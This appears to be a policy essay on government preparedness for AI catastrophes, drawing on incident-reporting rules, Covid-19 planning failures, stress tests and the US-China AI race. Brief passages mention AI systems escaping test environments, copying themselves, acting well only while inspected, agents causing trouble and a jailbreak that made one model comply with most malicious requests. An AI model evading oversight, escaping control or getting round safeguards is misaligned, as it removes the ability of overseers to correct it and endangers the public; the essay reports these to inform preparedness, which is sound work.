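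A government can partly solve this problem by imposing the same trigger on every company in its territory. Mengesha and colleagues want states to have the power to harmonise, check and enforce developers' commitments. Foreign rivals could still continue, so a national trigger puts the country at a greater disadvantage when its lead is short.

To set a common minimum for misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring expected harm:

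expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. A regulator could set a limit on this added harm and apply it to every developer.

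The numbers are hard to fill in. Even the present cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Anterola and colleagues had to assume values for many other inputs. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a limit. They had more success with AI that automates AI research, where they would measure whether a new model breaks the trend in the speed of AI progress. But such a model might speed up the development of its successors, leaving a government less time to respond once the trigger is reached.

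Qiao and colleagues want risk assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards when a danger is urgent and its harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They don't attach numbers to these conditions, so governments could agree on them more easily than on a dollar limit, but a company could also more easily dispute whether they had been met.

### When an incident should raise the alarm

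If-then commitments mostly concern what a model can do in tests. Governments also need triggers for what happens after a model is in use, and laws often set these too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models. Under both laws, developers mostly don't have to report an incident until harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn how it was used.

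Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would trigger a response immediately, even if nobody had yet been hurt: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Another criterion groups small incidents with a common cause, so a thousand minor failures of the same model can count as one serious failure. Other criteria cover whether the harm crosses borders and whether it can be reversed.

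The team tested the criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. State-backed cyber-espionage easily qualified for a response. A loss-of-control incident involving an autonomous agent warranted only an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the team had included as a near miss, was discarded. The test was small and the team had written the criteria itself, but the results suggest that even rules designed to catch early warnings can miss some of the incidents that matter most for catastrophic risk.

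Looser criteria would catch more real threats but raise more false alarms. After repeated false alarms, officials may ignore the next one, so the first response should be a small step, such as a call between governments or an inspection. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on should require stronger evidence.

### Whether a smaller disaster would prompt action

Some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a disaster bad enough to alarm them but small enough to recover from. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a careful version of this case. They think that binding international rules are nearly impossible while the United States and China put national advantage first, but that a crisis could briefly change this.

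Their evidence comes from other fields. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to binding safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the global financial system, and agreed stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked computers in over a third of National Health Service trusts in England, led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks. The attack produced few international rules because no international body had the authority or the plans to take the lead.

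COVID-19 and climate change did even less to produce a strong international system. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting reform when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. They chose only a few cases, so these conditions are plausible but not firmly established.

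An AI disaster might meet few of the conditions. A failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day would be more likely to meet them, since it would hurt every major power and central banks already work together. A cyberattack or an epidemic would be less likely to, because investigators might never prove that AI had played a decisive part, and governments could blame a rival. A country that believed its rival had used AI against it might well speed up its own AI development.

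Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argued in 2022 that warning shots, meaning AI disasters short of a catastrophe, would probably change little. In his view, governments had already failed an easier test with COVID-19, because even after the pandemic they had not agreed to ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, though few people had a stake in that research. He thought a ban on AI companies' work would be harder to bring about, because the companies have far more money and political support and the case against their work is more abstract.

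A single failure is limited evidence, and critics of Soares's argument point to several successes. Governments and companies fixed the Year 2000 computer bug before it did much damage, the United States helped to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and astronomers track dangerous asteroids with public money. The US government also restricted its own funding for dangerous pathogen research in 2025, three years after Soares wrote. But no powerful industry wanted to keep the Year 2000 bug, and one country's funding rules are much weaker than a global ban. Soares's argument is therefore stronger against the hope that a disaster would lead to a worldwide halt in AI development than against more modest hopes, such as compulsory incident reporting or a national shutdown power, which Britain's response to WannaCry makes more believable.

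A government that relies on a warning shot also needs enough time afterwards to decide on a response and build it. The floods of 1953 persuaded Britain to build the Thames Barrier and strengthen the estuary's other defences, but the work took 30 years. Nobody can arrange for a warning to come early enough, and the first serious AI disaster might be the one the government needed to prevent.

Governments can, however, shorten the time they need to decide. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before a crisis, with agreed limits on what AI may do and separate parts that negotiators can combine to fit the event. This worked for the 2016 agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which American officials had fully drafted years before countries adopted it. Prepared drafts also make it less likely that frightened politicians will write bad rules in a hurry. A government that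 expects to need trained inspectors or shutdown systems also has to start on those before the disaster.

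## What pandemics teach about preparedness, and what they do not

Britain began preparing for a pandemic early. Influenza topped its risk register from 2008, the government adopted a pandemic strategy in 2011, and officials rehearsed a severe outbreak in 2016. Little of this helped when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, and by June 2023 more than 225,000 people in the country had died with the disease. No other recent disaster has tested so many governments at once, so people who plan for AI catastrophes often use Covid-19 as a model.

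### A plan for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called this belief "dangerously mistaken" in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). The inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), found that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

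Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen, but she objects that it crowded out planning for anything else, although new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks in 2002 and 2012. The 2011 strategy covered only one type of pandemic. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, it also treated a certain level of illness and death as "inevitable", so officials planned to cope with the effects of a disease and gave little thought to stopping its spread. Britain therefore had no system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. When the pandemic came, ministers abandoned the strategy almost immediately.

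Mengesha and colleagues use this case to argue against planning for a single scenario. They say the preparations failed because planners did not foresee that people without symptoms would spread the virus. That explanation is doubtful, since Hallett's table of past pandemics lists widespread infection without symptoms for influenza too. A flu plan that included mass testing and contact tracing would probably have helped a lot against a coronavirus, so the plans' narrow range of responses may have done more damage than their focus on flu.

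Responsibility was also unclear. Hallett calls the emergency planning system "labyrinthine". Britain usually puts one ministry in charge of each kind of emergency. The health department was in charge of pandemics, but Covid-19 also closed schools, shops and places of worship. For emergencies that affect the whole country, she wants the government to replace this model with a committee under the prime minister or deputy prime minister. She also found that advisers suffered from groupthink and that ministers did not challenge them enough. She recommends bringing in "red teams", outsiders whose job is to find fault with a plan.

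Exercise Cygnus, the 2016 rehearsal, found that Britain's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". By 2019 the work that followed was two years behind schedule, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, and it slipped further when officials had to plan for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of every exercise within three months and an action plan within six.

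Better preparation might not have been enough, because a government with an excellent plan can still hesitate to use it. Hallett says only that Britain could have avoided some of the human and financial cost. A later report from the inquiry examined politicians' decisions once the virus was spreading, and North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict* reports that she summed up their response as "too little, too late".

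### Whether a preparedness score predicts anything

In October 2019 researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain came second. By June 2021 the United States had recorded about 640,000 more deaths than normal, the highest total of any country in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Its large population explains part of that total, but the country also did badly for its size and wealth.

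The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* defends the index by pointing out its main finding, that no country was fully prepared. The detailed scores in the GHS Index's *United States* profile partly support this defence. The United States scored 100 for emergency planning and 0 for exercising its plans. An average can hide a gap like that, and a single zero may matter more than several perfect scores if a response needs every part to work.

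Early studies suggested that countries with higher scores on the index had somewhat higher death rates from Covid-19. In 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their Covid-19 deaths per million up to July of that year and found a correlation of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same pattern at first in Britain and the larger EU countries, but it had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, so countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

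Early death counts were misleading partly because countries with good laboratories and registries find more of their cases and deaths, as *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* argues. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of all deaths above the normal level, whether or not doctors had recorded Covid-19 as the cause, and calculated

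mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American death rates for each age

A country has a ratio of 0.5 if it lost 5,000 people when American rates would have implied 10,000 deaths. Adjusting for age changed the correlation between the index and deaths from 0.11 to −0.39. After also accounting for national income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. The United States still ranked only 41st among 57 rich countries.

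The link between the index and deaths disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of these researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index. Age may also matter less than they suggest. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that adjusting for age barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries, though this adjustment has less effect when populations are similar in age.

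*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the conflicting results. Among the 59 countries studied, those with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly faded when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, but the pattern suggests that the index largely measures how rich and well run a country is.

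The findings for one part of the index, the risk environment, were consistent whichever estimates Ledesma and colleagues used. It includes effective government, inequality and public confidence, none of which a health ministry can buy in a year. Jang and colleagues also found it important, along with early detection. These studies do not prove whether specific preparations saved many lives, but they give reason to be wary of any ranking of countries' readiness for AI disasters that counts institutions and written plans, since the countries at the top may simply have more of everything.

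### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists speak of a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens politicians into spending money and creating new offices. The disease fades, other problems seem more urgent, and the money and staff go elsewhere until the next outbreak. A mild pandemic can make the neglect worse. In 2009 governments rushed to prepare for swine flu. It officially killed 457 people in Britain and had less impact than a typical flu season, so critics accused health authorities of overreacting.

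The White House has been through the cycle twice. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the Obama administration had a global health security team on the National Security Council. The Trump administration merged it into other teams in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19. Congress then tried to make such a team permanent by writing it into law, and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened in 2023.

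*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article by Akash Wasil in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, says the office was to be the president's principal adviser on pandemics, clarify which agency does what, and run drills. Wasil proposed it as a model for AI emergencies. Congress had created the office and defined its work, but a president who did not want it could leave it unstaffed, and the administration that began in January 2025 left it with almost no staff.

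Britain has kept up more of its effort so far. In its response to Hallett, the UK government accepted that it had to go further, and in autumn 2025 it ran another national pandemic exercise, Pegasus. Mengesha and colleagues report that the government's 2026 review of what the state can do in an emergency covered all 23 national response capabilities and included a red team for the first time. This effort will be tested when memories of Covid-19 fade, or when another crisis requires the same officials, as Brexit did.

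### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins them no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this with results from over 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. They then compared changes in spending in the three years before each election with changes in the vote for the president's party. They compared each county with itself over time to remove lasting differences between counties, and they allowed for nationwide swings.

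Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect anywhere near that of relief. The federal government spent in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

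Spending too little on disaster preparedness looks like a very poor bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next term by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total savings per dollar at about $15 when they included later years and allowed for interest and for defences wearing out.

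The $15 figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, which may have been the best ones available, so the next dollar might save less. And it comes from floods, storms and other disasters that happen somewhere in America every year, so nobody can apply it to AI.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending only when the money went directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparation for AI disasters would serve shared needs, so a minister who paid for it could expect to gain few votes.

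In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Most respondents kept their view after reading opposing arguments, and they favoured imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention. Actual local ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

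People may approve of prevention when it is described to them but overlook it when they vote, since the news covers relief and not the flood that a levee stopped. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, so politicians may not try to claim credit for preparing. If so, a government could benefit from publicising its exercises and what they improved. However, the surveys covered weather and disease, and voters may be less willing to pay for protection against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

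### What worked

Vaccines were the great success of the pandemic. Developing one usually takes years, but in 2020 it took less than a year. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January, the American company Moderna began its first human trial in March, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December.

Most of the preparation for Covid-19 vaccines happened long before the pandemic. Researchers had worked for decades on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and had learned to stop the body from reacting too strongly to it. Others had studied the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome and found how to hold its surface spike in the shape that best trains the immune system. Neither group knew that Covid-19 was coming, but their work was useful because it suited many possible viruses. Nobody could have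 done that work in the spring of 2020.

Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020, tackled a different delay. A company normally waits until trials show that a vaccine works before it pays for large-scale production. The government took on that financial risk so manufacturers could start making doses while trials continued. It also agreed in advance to buy vaccines. In its first order with Pfizer, for example, it agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it.

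The programme backed six main candidates that used three technologies. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was about 95%. Three had American authorisation by the end of February 2021. The others came late or never reached American patients, which was an accepted risk of backing several candidates. The programme cost about $18 billion, roughly a thousandth of what Covid-19 is thought to have cost the United States.

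Operation Warp Speed was improvised, which is evidence that a government can sometimes do without detailed plans. But it worked because the science existed, experienced companies could do the work, and everyone could agree on what a successful product would be. An AI emergency might offer none of these. No company yet knows how to reliably control a model much more capable than today's, so a government couldn't order a method for doing so the way it can order 100 million doses of a vaccine.

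In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the discovery of a pandemic threat. For vaccines, this means preparing prototypes for whole families of viruses and adapting the nearest one when a new disease appears. No new pandemic has tested the mission. Even if it succeeds, countries would still need testing, tracing and protective equipment to hold out until the vaccine came, because an epidemic can spread widely in less than 100 days. Britain went into lockdown less than eight weeks after reporting its first cases at the end of January 2020.

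### Where the comparison with AI holds

The case for early warning in pandemics applies well to AI. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so a government that acts a week sooner faces about a fifth as many. The same arithmetic would apply to malicious software that spreads between machines, or to a model that copies itself. But a warning about an unreleased model may have to come from inside one company, whereas doctors in thousands of hospitals can notice a strange pneumonia.

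Surge capacity, the ability to expand a service quickly in a crisis, also matters in both cases. Hallett found that British health and social care were running close to or beyond their limits before the pandemic. In an AI crisis, several ministries might need the AI Security Institute's specialists on the same day. A government could sign up engineers from universities and companies in advance, as armies do with reservists. Hallett also recommends "hibernated" studies, which scientists design before an outbreak and start as soon as one begins. Testers could likewise agree with companies in advance on how they would examine a model after a serious incident.

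Exercises are as useful for AI as for disease, but governments can just as easily fail to act on the findings. Britain's Cygnus exercise identified weaknesses in its pandemic planning, many of which remained when Covid-19 arrived. An AI exercise is worth running only if someone has the money and authority to fix the problems it exposes.

General-purpose tools are harder to find for AI threats than for pandemics. Health planners can prepare for "Disease X", their name for an unidentified future pathogen, because infectious diseases have enough in common that masks, ventilation and contact tracing work against many of them. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article points out that AI threats vary more, since they include stolen models, weapons made with a model's help and systems that escape control. Hospital backups and clear lines of command would help in several of these cases, but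 no single tool applies as broadly as a vaccine technology that scientists can adapt to a new virus in days.

Pandemic and AI preparedness may be most alike in their politics. AI preparedness competes for money with visible needs, nobody sees the benefits when it works, and the minister who funds it will probably have left office before anyone knows whether it was worthwhile. Unlike pandemic planners, though, those preparing for AI catastrophes have no past examples to point to.

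### Where the comparison breaks down

A virus can evolve to evade immunity, but it cannot read the government's response plan or behave well until an inspector has left. A capable AI system might do something like both, and a human attacker who uses AI certainly could. A pandemic exercise can therefore follow a script, but an exercise for a cyberattack or a loss of control needs a team that plays the opponent and changes tactics when the defenders do. Governments may also have to keep parts of their AI plans secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them. These differences do not apply to an AI disaster that begins with a simple malfunction.

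AI incidents may also unfold much faster than pandemics. Doctors detected the cluster of cases in Wuhan in late December 2019, and Britain's stay-at-home order came on 23 March 2020. Those twelve weeks were not enough for ministers to act well. If an AI model escaped, ministers might have only hours, too little time for a committee to meet, take advice and settle who is in charge. Ministers would have to agree beforehand on who may order what.

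Speed can also help defenders. A company can withdraw a model from all its customers or send out a software fix within hours, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Some AI disasters would unfold slowly, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

AI also differs from a pandemic in that most governments want the companies that create the danger to thrive. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article contrasts dangerous biological research, which it says can take place only in verified facilities, with powerful models, which come from technology companies with a "move fast and break things" culture. An official who proposes holding back a model threatens the interests of companies that employ people, pay taxes and lobby, and that the same government may have subsidised.

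That makes prevention harder politically but easier in practice. Governments know which few companies build frontier models and roughly where the data centres are, so they can ask for tests before release and inspect the security of the weights. A new coronavirus has no owner who can explain what it does or shut it down. New diseases can also emerge almost anywhere that people and animals meet, so most of the effort on pandemics has to go into detection and response. A larger share of the effort on AI should probably go into prevention, at least while only a few companies can build the most capable models.

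Pandemic planners also have a record to work from. Hallett's table of past epidemics includes seven that spread worldwide through the air since 1889.

| Began | Common name | Deaths worldwide | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Russian flu | 1 million | 132,000 |
| 1918 | Spanish flu | 50 million | 228,000 |
| 1957 | Asian flu | 1.1 million | 5,000 |
| 1968 | Hong Kong flu | 2 million | 37,500 |
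| 1977 | Russian flu | 700,000 | 6,000 |
| 2009 | Swine flu | 284,000 | 457 |
| 2019 | Covid-19 | 22 million | 226,000 |

From these rough estimates, a planner can expect a pandemic about every twenty years. The distribution of deaths has a fat tail, with the two worst pandemics causing over 90% of them. No such table exists for AI catastrophes, and scientists understand pathogens far better than the inner workings of frontier models.

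The lack of a record of AI catastrophes is a smaller handicap than it seems, however. British planners knew roughly how often pandemics came, but they could not tell from this whether the next one would kill 457 people or 228,000, or whether it would be influenza at all. The record did justify spending money. But in 2020 the country lacked a set of responses that would work against more than one disease. Capability-based planning could help governments develop responses that work against more than one kind of AI catastrophe.

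### Research that may create the danger

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter pathogens to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that they can learn which changes to watch for in nature. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, announced that they had changed a deadly bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the results would help scientists spot dangerous strains early and design vaccines. Critics replied that scientists could learn much the same from safer experiments, and that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The American government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, resumed it under stricter review in 2017 and restricted it again in 2025.

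A laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and Hallett notes that leaks become more likely as more laboratories do biological research. Hallett's table lists the 1977 flu as not having come from animals, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Investigators still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

Seven pandemics in 130 years works out to roughly a 5% chance each year. If a research programme made the average pandemic 2% less deadly, that would be worth as much as removing a 0.1% yearly chance of one. The programme would therefore do more harm than good if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic of average severity. The two sides disagree about how much such research would reduce deaths and how likely it is to start a pandemic, and neither is easy to measure.

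AI companies face a similar choice. Several say they must build the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. Testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them. The escape from an isolated test environment that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is the nearest thing AI has to a laboratory leak. As with virus research, the people who create the hazard are mostly careful and well-meaning, and they work in a few known places.

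Gain-of-function research is a better comparison for AI than Covid-19 when considering whether anyone should create a hazard, how secure the laboratory must be, and who outside it has a say. Covid-19 is more useful for understanding what happens once a hazard has spread.

Even so, a government would give up far more by banning frontier AI research than by banning gain-of-function research. An enhanced flu virus has almost no use outside the laboratory, and public money pays for much of the work, so a government can stop a good deal of it by withdrawing grants. Millions of people use frontier models, and because private investors pay for them, a government would need new legal powers to stop the work. The argument also applies more strongly to building a more capable model than to testing an existing one. A public institute that examines a company's finished model adds little danger if its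 own security is good, and it may find a fault the company missed.

### Reactors and banks

Nuclear power resembles AI in that governments promote the industry that creates the hazard. Regulators license each reactor, station inspectors at the plant and can order a shutdown. Engineers can also estimate the chance of a meltdown at a plant that has never had one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. That method depends on knowing how the parts work and how they fail together, and nobody can yet analyze a frontier model this way. A reactor's design may also stay much the same for decades, while a leading AI model is out of date within a year. Governments could therefore adapt nuclear inspections to AI more easily than these risk estimates.

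Bank stress tests come closer to what an AI exercise could be. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators asked the 19 largest banks to show how they would cope with a deeper recession. Nobody had to agree on how likely that recession was. Ten of the banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and the regulators made them raise it. Cygnus carried no such requirement, so a ministry that discovered it could not cope was free to carry on as before.

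A stress test with consequences can still use the wrong scenario. In 2022 the Federal Reserve tested large banks against a severe recession in which interest rates stayed near zero. Rates rose sharply instead. Silicon Valley Bank, which had not yet had to take the test, lost heavily on its bonds and collapsed in March 2023. Regulators would have learned little about the danger of rising rates from a pass on the 2022 test, just as ministers learned little about a coronavirus from a good plan for influenza.

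## Does leading in AI make a country safer?

Many officials and company leaders in the United States think the best way to prepare for an AI disaster is to stay ahead in AI. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). Clayton argued that month that being first makes the risks of AI easier to address. If he is right, a government hardly has to choose between leading in AI and preparing for disaster, because money spent on leading also makes the country safer.

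### The case for leading

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes one of the fullest cases that leading in AI makes a country safer. It assumes that someone will build very powerful AI soon, and that only the United States and China have labs that could do it. It argues that if those labs are close, companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. A country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. It also gets new capabilities first, so it can repair its defences before anyone uses similar capabilities to attack, and it can shape the rules that other countries adopt. A lead would also let the United States negotiate with China from strength. Anthropic adds that a Chinese lead would be far worse, because AI could free a dictatorship from its need for human enforcers.

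Anthropic recommends tighter controls on Chinese labs and would gain commercially from them, which is a reason to check each step of its argument carefully.

China has the talent, money and motive to build advanced AI, so the assumption that someone will build it is hard to deny outright. But China's pace depends partly on American companies. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by getting around export controls and distilling American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too.

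### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead in models run from about three to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the closest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. A Mozilla report put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is longer for hacking skills, where the top open-weight model scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as American controls tighten, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions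 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

These comparisons cover only published models. The true American lead could be longer, because American companies keep some of their best models to themselves, or shorter, because Chinese labs have begun to do the same.

The lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the rooftop cooling units at one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate how much power it could use, and from that how many chips it probably held. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

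The gap starts with chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's output, and Epoch AI, the research group behind both studies, calculates that even heavy smuggling of memory would raise that output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. China has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think could help it narrow the gap. But cheap power makes up for inefficient chips more easily than for a shortage of chips.

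### Whether the lead buys enough time

A country can use its lead in AI to slow down, as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models behave as intended. A lead of three to nine months is too short for that. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend the lead to 12–24 months, which would be roughly enough, but this depends on policies that governments may not adopt.

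Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks two years would still be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Delaying a training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These figures are the middle of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the proposed waiting period alone would use up most or all of a three-month lead.

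Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Americans are measuring the wrong lead over China and should look at computing power instead. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI systems do more of the research, having more chips becomes more like having more researchers. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On those figures, the American lab could match its rival's pace with under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety work, security and customers.

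This is the most promising answer to the problem of a short lead, but it works only if export controls hold and the lead is hard to steal. Parrack accepts that a rival that copied a model's weights or a company's research secrets could close much of the gap overnight, and that the leading labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. China might also pool its chips in one project while American companies divide theirs. Securing the labs looks like the best first use of any lead, because otherwise a country may slow down in reliance on a lead it has already lost.

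### Whether a leader would spend it

A country's lead in AI belongs to several competing companies. A company that spends three months on extra tests may stay ahead of every lab in China and still lose its customers to a rival in San Francisco. Economists call this a collective action problem, because everyone might gain if all the companies slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, report that Jack Clark of Anthropic describes AI this way.

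Companies have given up some speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead, and the company is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release, but only after its agents had caused trouble. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that nobody should rely on Anthropic to restrain itself, because it is winning the race, is about to sell shares to the public and is telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

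Companies will probably not slow down for much more than a few weeks, far short of a year, unless they know that their domestic rivals must do the same. Amodei says some ways of coordinating would be legally difficult without government support. The argument for leadership therefore works only if the leading country's government is willing to slow down its own companies. Vance's warning in Paris against restricting AI suggests that this willingness may be hard to obtain.

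### Defensive tools, standards and a hostile leader

There is good evidence that a country leading in AI gets defensive tools first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software weaknesses without human help. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American power grids and banks.

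Open-weight models are six to seven months behind on hacking skills, so defenders have about half a year to use their head start before anyone can download a similarly capable one. A browser company can send a fix to all its users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years to replace it. A head start also helps less against biological weapons, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge to be much easier to make than to defend against.

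The American lead has done less to raise safety standards. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results of safety tests by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, they found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings support the view that Chinese labs would be less careful if they led in AI, but they also mean that years of American leadership had not brought those labs up to American practice.

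TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that China described the American companies' proposal to slow down as a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Beijing could easily see this as a request to accept second place permanently.

The danger of falling behind in AI depends on what a lead lets a country do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and supply lines also decide wars. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. If so, a country that falls a few months behind can still catch up.

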